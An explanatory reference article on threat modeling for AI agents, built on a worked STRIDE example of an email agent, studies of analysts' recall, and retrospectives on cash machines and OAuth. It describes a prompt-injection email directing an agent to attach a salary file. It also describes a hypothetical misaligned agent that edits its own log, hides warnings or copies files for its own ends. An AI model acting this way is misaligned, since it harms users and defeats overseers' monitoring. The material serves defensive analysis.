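# Do Threat Models for AI Agents Anticipate the Failures That Occur?

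## What a threat model is and how to tell whether it anticipated a failure

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what the people responsible do about it. Software engineers write threat models early, while the product is still being designed, because a design is easier to change than finished code. Adam Shostack, who was in charge of threat modeling at Microsoft when he wrote *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), dates the company's first documented method to 1999. Companies, standards bodies and AI laboratories now also write threat models for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or contacting other systems. Some of these agents have since failed in public, so we can check whether the threat models anticipated those failures.

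Security people use the term "threat model" loosely. Shostack notes that someone who asks "what's your threat model?" may want to know what a system has to withstand, while someone who asks to see the threat model wants the analysis itself. Here the term always means the written analysis. One thing to look for in it is the adversary its authors had in mind.

### The four questions

Most current practice follows four questions whose wording took shape between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024) explains the wording in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. "What are we working on?" is meant to produce a shared picture of the system, and the word "we" limits each team to the parts it can change. "What can go wrong?" deliberately avoids the word "threat" because engineers argue about what counts as one. "What are we going to do about it?" allows a team to mitigate a risk,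 eliminate it by redesigning the feature, transfer it to someone else, or accept it.

The last question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that somebody had filed the bugs. Shostack now also uses it to check whether penetration tests, bug bounties and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems over the years. This is about as close as the standard method comes to testing a threat model against what later happened. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues conceded that the field had no established way to measure a threat model's quality. Two years later, Shostack still listed measurement among the open research problems.

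### A small threat model for an email agent

Suppose an office worker has an agent that can read her email and send replies from her account. When she types a request such as "answer everyone who wrote about Thursday's meeting", the agent finds those emails and replies to them. Her mailbox also contains a file of staff salaries.

The usual way to draw such a system is a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. Processes are running programs, here the agent and the mail server. Data stores hold data at rest, here the mailbox and a log of the agent's actions. Interactors are the people and outside systems at the system's edges, here the employee and everyone who writes to her. Data flows are the arrows between these elements. One carries messages from the mailbox into the agent's prompt, the text the language model works from, and another carries the agent's replies to the mail server.

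This first draft is incomplete because entries go into the log and nobody reads them. Hernan and colleagues found the same omission in their own worked example, a sales-reporting system for a fictional company, where figures went into a database and never came out. They consider the missing reader in scope for security purposes, although the customer had not mentioned one and a designer might have called the matter out of scope. So the email agent's diagram also needs an administrator who reads the log and a program to read it with.

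Trust boundaries come next. Data or commands cross one when they pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Shostack puts a boundary wherever the two sides operate at different privilege levels. The internet and the mail server need one between them because anyone can send the employee a message. The agent and the log also need one for the log to be useful after something goes wrong.

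A stranger's message passes through the mail server and the mailbox into the agent's prompt, where it sits beside the employee's request. An analyst can draw another boundary between the two, but no program enforces it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed at the root by separating commands from data. David C doubts that language models will ever allow the same fix.

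Once the diagram is finished, the analyst goes through it with a checklist. The best known is Microsoft's STRIDE, named for its six threat types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) pairs each type with the security property it violates. It also reports that Microsoft used to ask its developers to brainstorm and found that brainstorming works a lot better with some structure. In the version that Hernan and colleagues describe, all six types apply to a process. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow or data store, and spoofing and repudiation apply to an interactor. The analyst therefore has twelve questions to ask about the email agent's two main processes alone. One threat of each type is enough to show the method.

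| STRIDE type | Property at stake | Element | A threat to the email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Correspondent | A stranger writes under the finance director's name and the agent answers as if to her |
| Tampering | Integrity | Mailbox | An intruder changes the bank details in a stored invoice, which the agent then forwards |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Log | The employee denies having asked for a message, and the log cannot settle the matter |
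| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Flow from agent to mail server | The agent attaches the salary file to a reply that goes outside the company |
| Denial of service | Availability | Agent | Thousands of long messages use up the agent's computing budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Agent | A stranger, who may only send mail, gets the agent to use the employee's right to open files |

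Shostack's stock example of repudiation is a person who claims "I didn't send that email", and the threat type exists because such people may be lying. When an agent shares the account, the claim may well be true, because the agent could have sent the email.

Finally, the team decides what to do about each row. It might accept the denial-of-service threat, since a day without automatic replies would do little harm. For the elevation-of-privilege threat, it could limit the agent to writing drafts or require the employee's approval for every attachment. David C favors fixed safeguards like these, which do not depend on a language model's judgment, over attempts to keep malicious text from reaching the model. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.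 A stranger has no right to the salary file, so under this rule an agent with a stranger's message in its prompt would lose access to the file.

Analyzing a system one element at a time can miss threats to the whole. Hernan and colleagues warn that threats often appear only when systems are joined, because the larger system breaks assumptions that the smaller ones relied on. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem among software engineering students, who tended to concentrate on single components and discount threats to the whole when they used STRIDE alone. This weakness matters for agents, which largely work by joining systems together, but the older methods are still used for them. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*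 (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comment on agent security, commenters widely agreed that established security practice still applies but needs adapting.

### Four adversaries, one salary file

The table above does not show who wants the harm, or whether anyone does. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from 2012, divides threat sources into adversarial, accidental, structural (such as equipment that wears out) and environmental (such as floods). Analysts rate an adversary by capability, intent and targeting, and an accident only by how far its effects would spread. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the risks of AI similarly. The hostile party is the user in cases of misuse and the AI system itself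 in cases of misalignment. Mistakes have no hostile party, and structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations or systems.

Four sources of trouble matter most for an agent at work, and any of them can cause the salary file to leave the company.

An outside attacker may bypass the agent by stealing the password or access token it uses, or by exploiting a flaw in the mail server, and then take the file himself. The threats and defenses are then the same as for any mail program. The defenses are strong authentication, prompt patching, and alerts on strange logins.

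The attacker could instead write to the employee and include a line telling the assistant to reply with the salary file attached. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. An agent that acts for an outsider in this way is an injected agent. The list should now include every incoming message as a possible command. Authentication doesn't prevent this attack, because the genuine agent sends the file with genuine credentials.

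A misaligned agent knowingly acts against what its developer or user intends, with no outsider directing it. To account for this, the analyst has to redraw the diagram with a boundary around the agent, which was previously on the trusted side. The analyst also adds new threats to the list. The agent could edit its own log, hide a warning message from the employee, or copy the salary file somewhere for a purpose of its own. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, using monitoring and access control to restrain it.

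Failures can also come from a careless user, meaning a legitimate user or operator who gives an agent too much access, a bad instruction or too little supervision. For example, an employee tells the agent to send the new accountant "everything about payroll" and mistypes the address. STRIDE is poorly suited to this case. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* describes tampering as changing data without authorization and information disclosure as seeing data without permission, but the employee in a sense authorized everything the agent did. An analyst could still file the event under information disclosure, but the checklist would probably not have led anyone to anticipate it, because its questions are about people who exceed their rights. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* partly fills this gap by telling teams to model accidental misuse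 alongside adversaries, including misuse by users who trust the system too much or assume safeguards that do not exist.

A no-attacker failure is harm that an agent does without a hostile party triggering it. A careless user often contributes. Whether the agent also acted knowingly can be hard to establish, and depends on what "knowingly" means. Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly, to include a learned "instinctive" bias and even a model that training has convinced that some harmful action is good. Under a stricter definition, many of the same events would be mistakes. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) avoids this problem. Besides adversarial attacks and deliberately backdoored models, it has a category for uncompromised models whose behavior still threatens security, regardless of what the models knew.

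A defense against one of these adversaries may not work against another. A filter for injected instructions will not flag the employee's careless request, and a well-protected password does nothing to stop a misaligned agent. Moving the salary file out of the mailbox, however, would help in all four cases.

### Grades of anticipation

Only a document dated before a failure can count as having anticipated it. The version matters because it is good practice to keep revising a threat model, and a version revised after an incident will usually include that incident.

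It also matters who wrote the threat model. An operator's own threat model describes the actual system, including its permissions and boundaries, but operators seldom have to publish it. Outsiders often have only a general list, written by a standards group or a vendor for every agent of a certain kind. Shostack, in a paper on power and threat modeling, similarly observes that a system's creators and its outside analysts have different information and choices. A threat missing from the general list may still appear in the operator's private threat model. Each case in the later sections therefore states whether the operator's own threat model was public or only a general list existed.

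We then give what the earlier document contained one of five grades. The right-hand column shows how each grade applies to the example of the injected message that leads to the theft of the salary file.

| Grade | What the earlier document contains | The email agent's threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing that covers the failure, even loosely | Deals only with stolen passwords and flaws in the mail server |
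| Excluded from scope | A mention of this kind of failure, which the authors set aside | Notes that message text might mislead the model and leaves that to the model's supplier |
| Broad category only | A heading that takes in the failure, with no account of how it would happen | Lists "information disclosure by the agent" |
| Named but uncontrolled | A description of the failure, which the authors judged unlikely or left without a control | Describes an injected message, rates it improbable and moves on |
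| Controlled, but the control failed | A description and a control that did not hold | Prescribes a filter for injected instructions, which the attacker's wording gets past |

The scale is original to this reference, and other writers could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere, but it has a partial precedent in risk analysis. In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, Aven (2015) distinguishes three kinds of surprising extreme event: those unknown to everyone, those unknown to the analysts but known to others, and those that people dismissed as too improbable. He separates them because they need different remedies. The grades here are separated for the same reason, since a threat missing from the document needed someone to think of it, while a threat listed without a control needed someone to act on it.

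Exclusion should have its own grade because authors do it openly and often for good reasons. The templates in NIST's 2012 guide have a yes-or-no column for whether each threat source is in scope. Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes because they think testing and other ordinary safety engineering already make severe harm from them very unlikely. By severe harm they mean harm to humanity at large, so if an agent wipes out one company's records by mistake, the failure is outside their paper's scope both because it is a mistake and because the harm is too small. They did not overlook this kind of failure, but a company that relied on their paper alone would be no better protected than if they had.

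One grade applies to threats that authors named but judged unlikely. Microsoft's guidance on AI systems warns against discounting threats because they are rare. Risk managers have traditionally multiplied impact by likelihood, which gives a severe but rare event a low score. But behavior that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide.

Most of the difficult grading decisions are between a broad category and a named threat. In these grades, a document names a threat if it identifies the cause, the entry point and the resulting harm in enough detail that an engineer could have chosen a control from the description. For example, "an outsider's email instructs the agent to send internal files" is a named threat, while "data leakage" is only a broad category.

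The grades measure only whether a threat model anticipated the failure. A company whose filter for injected messages failed would get a different grade from one that never considered such messages, even though both lost the salary file.

### Why incidents alone mislead

If we score a threat model by the share of collected incidents it listed, the score will be biased against the model, and the bias can be very large.

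Suppose a system faces 100 threats and its threat model lists 80. The controls for the listed threats stop 95 percent of them, so 76 are stopped and 4 get through. Those 4 and the 20 unlisted threats cause one incident each, so the threat model anticipated 4 of the 24 incidents, or 17 percent. Someone who read only the incident reports would conclude that the threat model had missed most of the threats, even though it listed 80 percent of them.

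The general form is short. Let *r* be the share of valid threats that the model lists, which researchers call its recall, and let *c* be the share of listed threats that the controls stop. If every threat that gets through causes one incident, the listed share of incidents is

*r*(1 − *c*) / [*r*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *r*)].

With *r* at 0.8 and no working controls, the formula gives 80 percent, the true figure. With the same list, it gives 67 percent if controls stop half of the listed threats, 17 percent if they stop 95 percent, and about 4 percent if they stop 99 percent. A threat model therefore looks worse in the incident record when a company acts on it more effectively. One could calculate recall from incidents if one knew *c*, but finding *c* requires a count of failed attacks, which an incident record does not contain.

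Some real threats cause more incidents than others, and attackers adapt. NIST's 2012 guide calls it "threat shifting" when adversaries change their plans to get around the safeguards they perceive. An attacker who runs into a control on a listed threat may look for an unlisted one, which would further reduce the share of incidents that come from listed threats.

A different bias makes foresight look better than it was. Nearly any security failure fits at least one of STRIDE's six types, so a threat model that listed only those six names would "cover" almost every incident. The types also overlap. In their sales example, Hernan and colleagues classify deleting a salesperson from a list as tampering, note that it could also count as denial of service, and advise readers not to get hung up on the terminology. That is sound advice for designers, since either label leads them to protect the list.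 In a retrospective, however, a grader who already knows what happened has more than one heading under which to count the event as "anticipated". The separate grade for broad categories is meant to keep such matches from counting as foresight. Very long lists cause a similar problem, because a list of everything imaginable has perfect recall but poor precision, which is the share of listed threats that are valid.

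### The objection that threat models are not forecasts

Many practitioners would say that grading threat models on their predictions misses the point, because people write them to make better design decisions, and a good decision does not require a correct prediction. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement by fifteen practitioners, describes the best use of threat modeling as improving a system's security and privacy, and its signatories prefer continuous refinement to a single delivery. When a reviewer asked Shostack for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, he answered that he claimed only that they were useful. Microsoft opens its guidance on AI systems by admitting that nobody can anticipate every misuse, and recommends limiting the damage that any failure can do.

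The email agent example partly supports them. A team that had never heard of prompt injection might still have limited the agent to writing drafts because it worried about embarrassing typos. A stranger's message could still have put the salary file into a draft, but the employee would have had a chance to notice before sending it. The threat model would get the grade "absent" for this attack, even though the design did much to block it. A low grade is therefore weak evidence of a bad design, and it is worth checking in each case whether some general limit on the agent would have contained the unforeseen harm.

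The objection is much weaker when a threat model leaves out a whole adversary, because a team that considers only outsiders has little reason to set general limits such as keeping the agent from editing its own log. It is weaker still for AI laboratories, which use threat models partly as forecasts. Shah and colleagues describe misuse threat modeling as a search for the most plausible pathways to severe harm, which the company uses to decide which dangerous capabilities to test for. If the tests show that a model lacks those capabilities, the company can argue that the model needs no mitigations. But a pathway that nobody wrote down may go untested, and the company's argument then doesn't cover it.

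## STRIDE in controlled studies: how many threats trained analysts miss

Incident records are a biased measure of what an analyst overlooked, so experiments use a reference list of threats instead. Several teams analyze the same design on paper, and researchers count how many of the listed threats each team found. In the two experiments that measured recall this way, groups of students trained in STRIDE found on average between 31 and 62 percent of the listed threats.

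### Precision, recall and productivity

A threat that a team reports correctly is a true positive (*TP*). A false positive (*FP*) is a reported threat that the researchers judge wrong or unrealistic, and a false negative (*FN*) is a threat on the reference list that the team did not report. Then

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

productivity = *TP* / hours worked

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen knew of no earlier measurements of STRIDE when they wrote *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015). One team in their study reported 21 threats, of which 18 were correct, a precision of 0.86. It overlooked 44 threats that applied, so it found only 18 of 62, a recall of 0.29.

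The teams in the main study averaged 21.1 correct threats in 25.1 hours of work, or about 0.8 an hour. Scandariato and colleagues instead averaged the teams' individual rates and got 0.9 an hour, or 1.8 excluding the time spent writing up the threats.

### Threats missed with the handbook open

The main study had 41 master's students in ten teams. They analyzed an online publishing system for a newspaper, used by journalists, advertisers and subscribers. The students had lectures on STRIDE, about 50 pages of documentation, a four-hour lab and then ten days to finish at home. They received more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had two hours at most.

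Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. Eight of the ten teams found less than 40% of the threats, but one team found 53 of the 55. That team also reported the most incorrect threats, 15.

Teams overlooked denial of service threats most, missing almost three for every one they found. About half of the repudiation threats they reported were wrong. Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that the teams kept forgetting and found none. They suspect that the number of threats overwhelmed the students. STRIDE's handbook arranges example threats in trees, with 20 end points for denial of service and 16 for information disclosure. Teams that spent longer on the work did not find more correct threats. The students seemed unaware of how many threats they had missed.

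The researchers built the reference list from the same trees, keeping the examples that applied to the publishing system. A team needed to illustrate each example only once to get credit. The threats the students missed were therefore described in the handbook they had in front of them.

In the third year of the study, 16 more students first added login and permission controls to the system and then analyzed it. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31. They also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE, and the later ones were better. Before the analysis, every team assumed that some kind of login existed, although the assignment had asked for authentication requirements. Afterwards, teams called for hard-to-guess credentials, session timeouts and a way for customers to check that they had reached the real system. Some of this improvement may have come from taking a second look,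 since there was no comparison group that revised its requirements without STRIDE. Still, an analysis can apparently improve a design even when it misses two thirds of the listed threats.

### Single elements or pairs

The email agent example used STRIDE per element, in which the analyst examines one element of the diagram at a time. In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst examines an element together with whatever it exchanges data with, such as a sensor and the gateway that receives its readings. This wider view might reveal more threats.

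Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested the per-element and per-interaction variants of STRIDE on 110 master's students in 27 teams. The teams analyzed a home-monitoring system in which a gateway in the house passes sensor readings to a cloud service. Recall was 0.62 for the per-element teams and 0.49 for the per-interaction teams, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Precision was 0.60 for both. The per-interaction method has a more complicated reference chart, which may have slowed its users down, so the result does not show that looking at connections is a bad idea.

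*Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (Tuma, 2021), the doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, reports that most teams were better at identifying threats from outsiders than from insiders, and that the insider threats they described were very often unrealistic. This weakness matters for AI agents because a careless user and a misaligned agent both act from inside the system.

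*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students, most of them working in pairs. This time the interaction method had slightly higher precision and productivity, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A separate test did not show that the methods were equivalent. The replication did not count missed threats, so only the original experiment supports its main finding, the difference in recall.

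| Study | System and method | Teams | Precision | Recall | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, main study | Publishing, per element | 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | Publishing with access controls, per element | 4 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Home monitoring, per element | 14 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 4.35 |
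| Tuma and Scandariato | Home monitoring, per interaction | 13 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 3.27 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Home monitoring, per element | 12 | 0.40 | Not measured | 2.5 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Home monitoring, per interaction | 10 | 0.43 | Not measured | 3.57 |

The hourly rates for the publishing system are not comparable with the others because Scandariato and colleagues added up every team member's hours, while the later experiments timed each team as a unit. Precision in the replication was low partly because Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as false if the students left out its description, and some teams listed threat types in bulk without describing them. One pair submitted 70 threats, of which 7 were correct.

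### Practitioners and vague threats

Practitioners make different mistakes. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed seven practitioners analyzing a phone app that updates a vehicle's control software. Three used STRIDE per element, and four used eSTRIDE, an extension that Tuma helped devise. In eSTRIDE, analysts first decide which assets matter most and then look only for threats to those.

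The STRIDE team documented 27 threats, of which 12 were correct and 15 were too vague to judge. The eSTRIDE team documented 13, all of them correct. One of the vague entries read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team described the same threat by saying what data an attacker could collect and what it would give access to. Many of the 15 vague entries would count only as a broad category in the grades of anticipation used here, so the STRIDE team anticipated less than the length of its list suggests. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), which describes an experiment with 46 students, deals with this problem by sorting attack scenarios into generic, outlined and custom ones before comparing the groups.

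The eSTRIDE team found eight high-priority threats. The STRIDE team found four of those eight and no others. It had considered and dismissed some of the more serious threats it missed, writing in one case, "Repudiation is not a problem."

Tuma and colleagues had no reference list, so they could not measure recall, but the overlap between the two teams' lists sets an upper limit on it. Together the teams found 19 different correct threats, six of which appeared on both lists. Neither team found more than 13, so neither had a recall above 68 percent. The teams also disagreed about what counts as a threat. The eSTRIDE team had considered three of the six threats that only the STRIDE team documented, but judged the attacks infeasible.

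Each method had only one team, so the difference could easily come from the people. The eSTRIDE team also had an extra member, and one of the method's inventors graded the results, though industry experts checked her grading. In 2021, Tuma and colleagues compared the methods again with 15 participants at two automotive organizations. Participants using eSTRIDE again found twice as many high-priority threats, but the total number of threats was the same for both methods. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results.

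### Language models as threat modelers

Language models could help an analyst find threats or check those already on the list. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) is a registered report on checking, which sets out the hypotheses and methods before the main data collection. The planned experiment would test whether practitioners judge threats better with a data-flow diagram, a language model or both than with neither, and better with both than with only one.

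In a pilot, 41 students each judged ten real threats and ten bogus ones, drawn from two common software tasks. Some of the students could consult ChatGPT-3.5.

| Material | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and language model | 8.1 | 7.4 |

The model made students more willing to accept threats of both kinds. Based on these averages, students with both aids had a precision of about 0.52, compared with 0.50 for accepting every threat. Everyone who consulted the model took its first answer. The groups were small and the model is now very old, so the pilot is better evidence about how novices use advice than about what current models can do.

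Trials from 2026 test other parts of threat modelling. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) compares general-purpose models with models trained further on cybersecurity and telecommunications text. The models receive six threats, which together cover all six STRIDE types, and must assign each threat to the right type. Because the threats are supplied, a model could do this perfectly and still be poor at finding them.

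*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) comes closer to testing discovery. It compares threat models, including some produced by language models, with the known vulnerabilities of test applications. Earlier work mostly compared a tool's output with lists written by people. A known vulnerability is firmer evidence than an expert's opinion, but it takes judgment to match a threat model, which describes a design, to specific flaws in a finished program.

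### Threats that nobody asked about

Joshi and colleagues found that students who used STRIDE alone tended to discount threats to the whole system. They scored 15 projects, in which teams had built a copy of a software package registry, from 0 to 3 on several skills. All three cohorts did well on STRIDE, averaging 2.4 or higher. The two cohorts without lessons in systems thinking averaged 1.4 on recognizing relationships between components, while the cohort with them averaged 2.8. Many of the weaker projects left out threats from interactions or mentioned them only in passing. Others had diagrams that were missing some components or trust boundaries, which makes such threats harder to see.

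The lessons may not fully explain the successful cohort's results. This cohort also had a new modeling tool, and its assignment included an explicit question about a risk that emerges from several components together. That question may well have helped. Teams also had to say whether they had found this risk during STRIDE or "only just now". The scores measure the quality of the answers, so they do not show what share of the interaction threats any team found.

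Practitioners seem to benefit from prompting too. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners tried three threat-modeling methods on systems that include generative AI. They considered prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information the most valuable threats the methods brought up. One participant said of data leakage through cloud services that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The two methods that explicitly cover who might attack got slightly higher ratings, perhaps for that reason. These findings are opinions about usefulness, and nobody counted the threats participants still missed.

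### Recall against later events

The recall figures come from students, and professionals may do better. Between a fifth and three fifths of the students' threats were clearly wrong, but neither professional team in the 2019 automotive study reported any that were. Tuma and Mbaka (2022) also note in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* that experts' lists tend to be spread more evenly over the six types. The systems studied were fairly small. Diagrams in the main publishing study averaged 14 elements, although Scandariato and colleagues point out that practitioners analyze diagrams of similar size.

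The reference lists are a more serious limitation. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it matched an example in STRIDE's trees. A real threat missing from the trees would therefore have counted as a false positive and lowered the team's precision. In the home-monitoring experiment, Tuma wrote a separate reference list for each team, based on the diagram the team had drawn. A threat to a component that the team forgot to draw could therefore be left out of the count. Test applications with known vulnerabilities avoid some of these problems, but they cannot show whether an analyst would foresee a kind of attack that nobody has recorded.

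For these reasons, recall against an expert list can differ greatly from recall against later events. Let *q* be the share of later harmful events whose threats were on the expert list. Let *a* be the share of those events that the analyst anticipated, and *b* the share that the analyst anticipated among the remaining events. The analyst's recall against events is then

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Suppose the expert list covers half of the later events and the analyst thinks of nothing outside it. If *a* is 0.36, as in the publishing study, the analyst would have anticipated 18 percent of the events. Even an analyst who reproduced the whole expert list would have anticipated 50 percent.

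The experiment can also underestimate how much an analyst anticipates. Expert lists give trivial and disastrous threats the same weight, and many of the listed threats may never happen. If attackers mostly use well-known methods that nearly every analyst writes down, *a* could be 0.9 for an analyst who found only 36 percent of the list. With *q* at 0.8 and *b* still zero, that analyst would have anticipated 72 percent of the events, twice the experiment's figure.

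## Cash machines, OAuth and Microsoft's signing key: what software retrospectives found

We can compare an expert's threat list with later events only after a system has been in use for some time and someone has published an account of how it failed. Many such accounts exist for ordinary software, and this section uses three. They cover British cash machines around 1990, OAuth (a protocol that lets one website act for a user on another) and a 2023 break-in at Microsoft. All three concern credentials, meaning the PINs, tokens and keys that let someone act as an account's owner.

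### Cash machines built for the wrong thieves

A cash machine has to check that the person using a card knows its PIN. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) explains the usual method. The bank encrypts the account number with a secret "PIN key" and converts the start of the result into four digits. In Anderson's example, account number 8807012345691715 gives 0224. The bank then adds an offset, here 6565, digit by digit to produce the customer's chosen PIN, 6789. Anyone who learns the PIN key can forge a card for any customer.

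The designers therefore concentrated on keeping keys secret. They sold banks "security modules", essentially PCs in safes, so that a bank's own programmers would see keys and PINs only in encrypted form. Two officials each carried one part of another key to the branch and typed it into the machine. The designers wanted to make systematic fraud impossible unless at least two bank employees worked together. They imagined outside criminals with the skills of a government signals agency. Anderson traces this to the cryptographers the companies hired early on from government, who brought military ideas about secrecy with them.

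The thieves he found needed much less skill. A bank clerk in Hastings issued an extra card on a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank's mailed statements omitted any item that a cash machine had already printed on a statement, which let the clerk hide the thefts from the customer. Two men convicted in Winchester stood in cash-machine queues, watched customers type their PINs and picked up their discarded receipts. The receipts showed the full account number, which the men copied onto blank cards. One make of machine paid out ten banknotes to anyone who typed a 14-digit test sequence, which a bank had printed in its branch manual.

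Another large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card without tying it to the account number. Criminals took 15 years to work out that a thief could change the account number on his own card to a stranger's and withdraw the stranger's money with his own PIN.

Anderson also collected weaknesses in the encryption equipment, the kind its makers worried about most. Only two led to losses, and he thinks both could just as easily count as poor implementation. He concluded that "the threat model was completely wrong".

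Anderson's evidence may exaggerate the contrast. He gathered it as an expert witness for customers who were suing their banks, in a case that involved 2,000 people, 13 banks and £2 million in refunds, according to his 2015 talk *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*. He therefore saw mostly frauds that customers had noticed and that somebody could explain. A thief who had extracted a PIN key would also have left unexplained withdrawals, and some of those may never have been explained. Technical attacks may also be missing from the incident record because the encryption worked.

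US figures weaken that explanation. At least 1,000 US banks processed their own transactions, but only 300 processing centers had installed security modules by late 1990. Programmers at many of the others could have found the PIN key without much effort, yet Anderson found few technical thefts. Most of the frauds he studied were British, however, so the US figures don't rule it out.

### Why the designers never heard about the frauds

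British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault. When customers complained about withdrawals they had not made, the banks told them they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives must have robbed them. The banks kept no central record of complaints, so nobody could monitor fraud properly.

They also wrongly assumed that disputed withdrawals near a customer's home had to be the customer's fault, reasoning that a computer security problem would scatter them across the country. A dishonest clerk at the local branch would also steal near the customer's home. Employees who knew better had reasons to keep quiet. When one bank dropped its two-person procedures to cut costs, losses rose tenfold, but managers in the affected departments did not want to risk their careers by objecting.

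Banks did not always change their practices, even after a fraud was publicized. A fired technician had used the receipt trick in New York several years before the Winchester case and stolen over $80,000. The bank that was the Winchester pair's main victim stopped printing full account numbers only in mid-1992, after Anderson had repeated the fraud on television.

Anderson contrasts this with aviation, where experts from several organizations investigate a crash and flying instructors pass on what they learn. US banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer had committed fraud, which he says encouraged them to develop better security. In Britain, information came out through lawsuits. A minister said in June 1992 that errors affected at most two of the three million transactions made each day. Under pressure from the litigation, that estimate rose in steps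 to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times as high.

Anderson describes an industry consensus rather than a single dated document, so any grade is provisional. The designers anticipated theft by a lone employee and tried to prevent it, so the Hastings case counts as "controlled, but the control failed". On Anderson's account, the attack by the men in the queue gets the grade "absent". The banks' basic mistakes with the equipment get the same grade, because the designers assumed that banks would have the necessary expertise or hire it.

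### OAuth's published threat model

OAuth 2.0 lets a website act for a user at another service without learning her password. Suppose a photo-printing site wants to fetch her pictures from the service that stores them (the provider). The site sends her browser to the provider, where she logs in and approves the request. The provider sends her browser back to the site with an authorization code. The site then contacts the provider directly and exchanges the code for an access token, which gives it temporary access to her pictures. Many sites also use OAuth to log users in, asking the provider only who the user is.

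OAuth's threat model, unlike that of the cash machines, is a public, dated document. *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt, 2013) lists 50 threats. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 6819 after public review. The assumed attacker has unlimited resources, can eavesdrop on traffic between the site and the provider, and may control two of the three parties to the protocol. Besides attackers, the list includes a user who unintentionally grants too much access, which is a careless user in the sense used here.

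Three years later, Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, tried to prove mathematically that the protocol was secure. Their model of the web included dishonest sites, providers and browsers. They assumed that honest parties followed the published security advice, including the 2013 document. While attempting the proof, they discovered four attacks.

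One of these depends on how browsers follow redirects. The OAuth standard treated the type of redirect as an implementation detail, but with a 307 redirect the browser resends whatever the user has just submitted. If a provider uses one immediately after a user logs in, the browser sends her password to the site she is returning to, and a dishonest site can keep it.

### The mix-up attack, step by step

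The identity-provider mix-up attack works against a site that offers several providers, remembers which one the user picked, and has them all send users back to the same address. The attacker runs one of those providers. The simpler version goes as follows.

1. The user picks the attacker's provider. The site records her choice and sends her browser there.
2. The attacker's provider immediately forwards her browser to an honest provider. The attacker fills in the ID under which the honest provider knows the site, which is public, so the request looks like an ordinary one from the site.
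3. The user logs in at the honest provider and approves the request. The honest provider sends her browser back to the site with an authorization code.
4. The site's record names the attacker's provider, so the site sends the code there to exchange it for a token.
5. The attacker now holds a valid code from the honest provider. If that provider has not given the site a secret to identify itself with, he exchanges the code for a token and takes the user's data. Otherwise he starts his own login at the site, chooses the honest provider and submits the stolen code. The site exchanges it and logs him in as her.

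A vigilant user might notice in step 3 that she is logging in at a provider she did not choose. Another version of the attack removes this clue. She picks the honest provider, but if her first click travels unencrypted, an attacker on the same wifi network can change her choice on its way to the site, then change the site's reply so that her browser still goes to the honest provider. Fett and colleagues point out that the need to encrypt the click is not obvious, since it contains no password.

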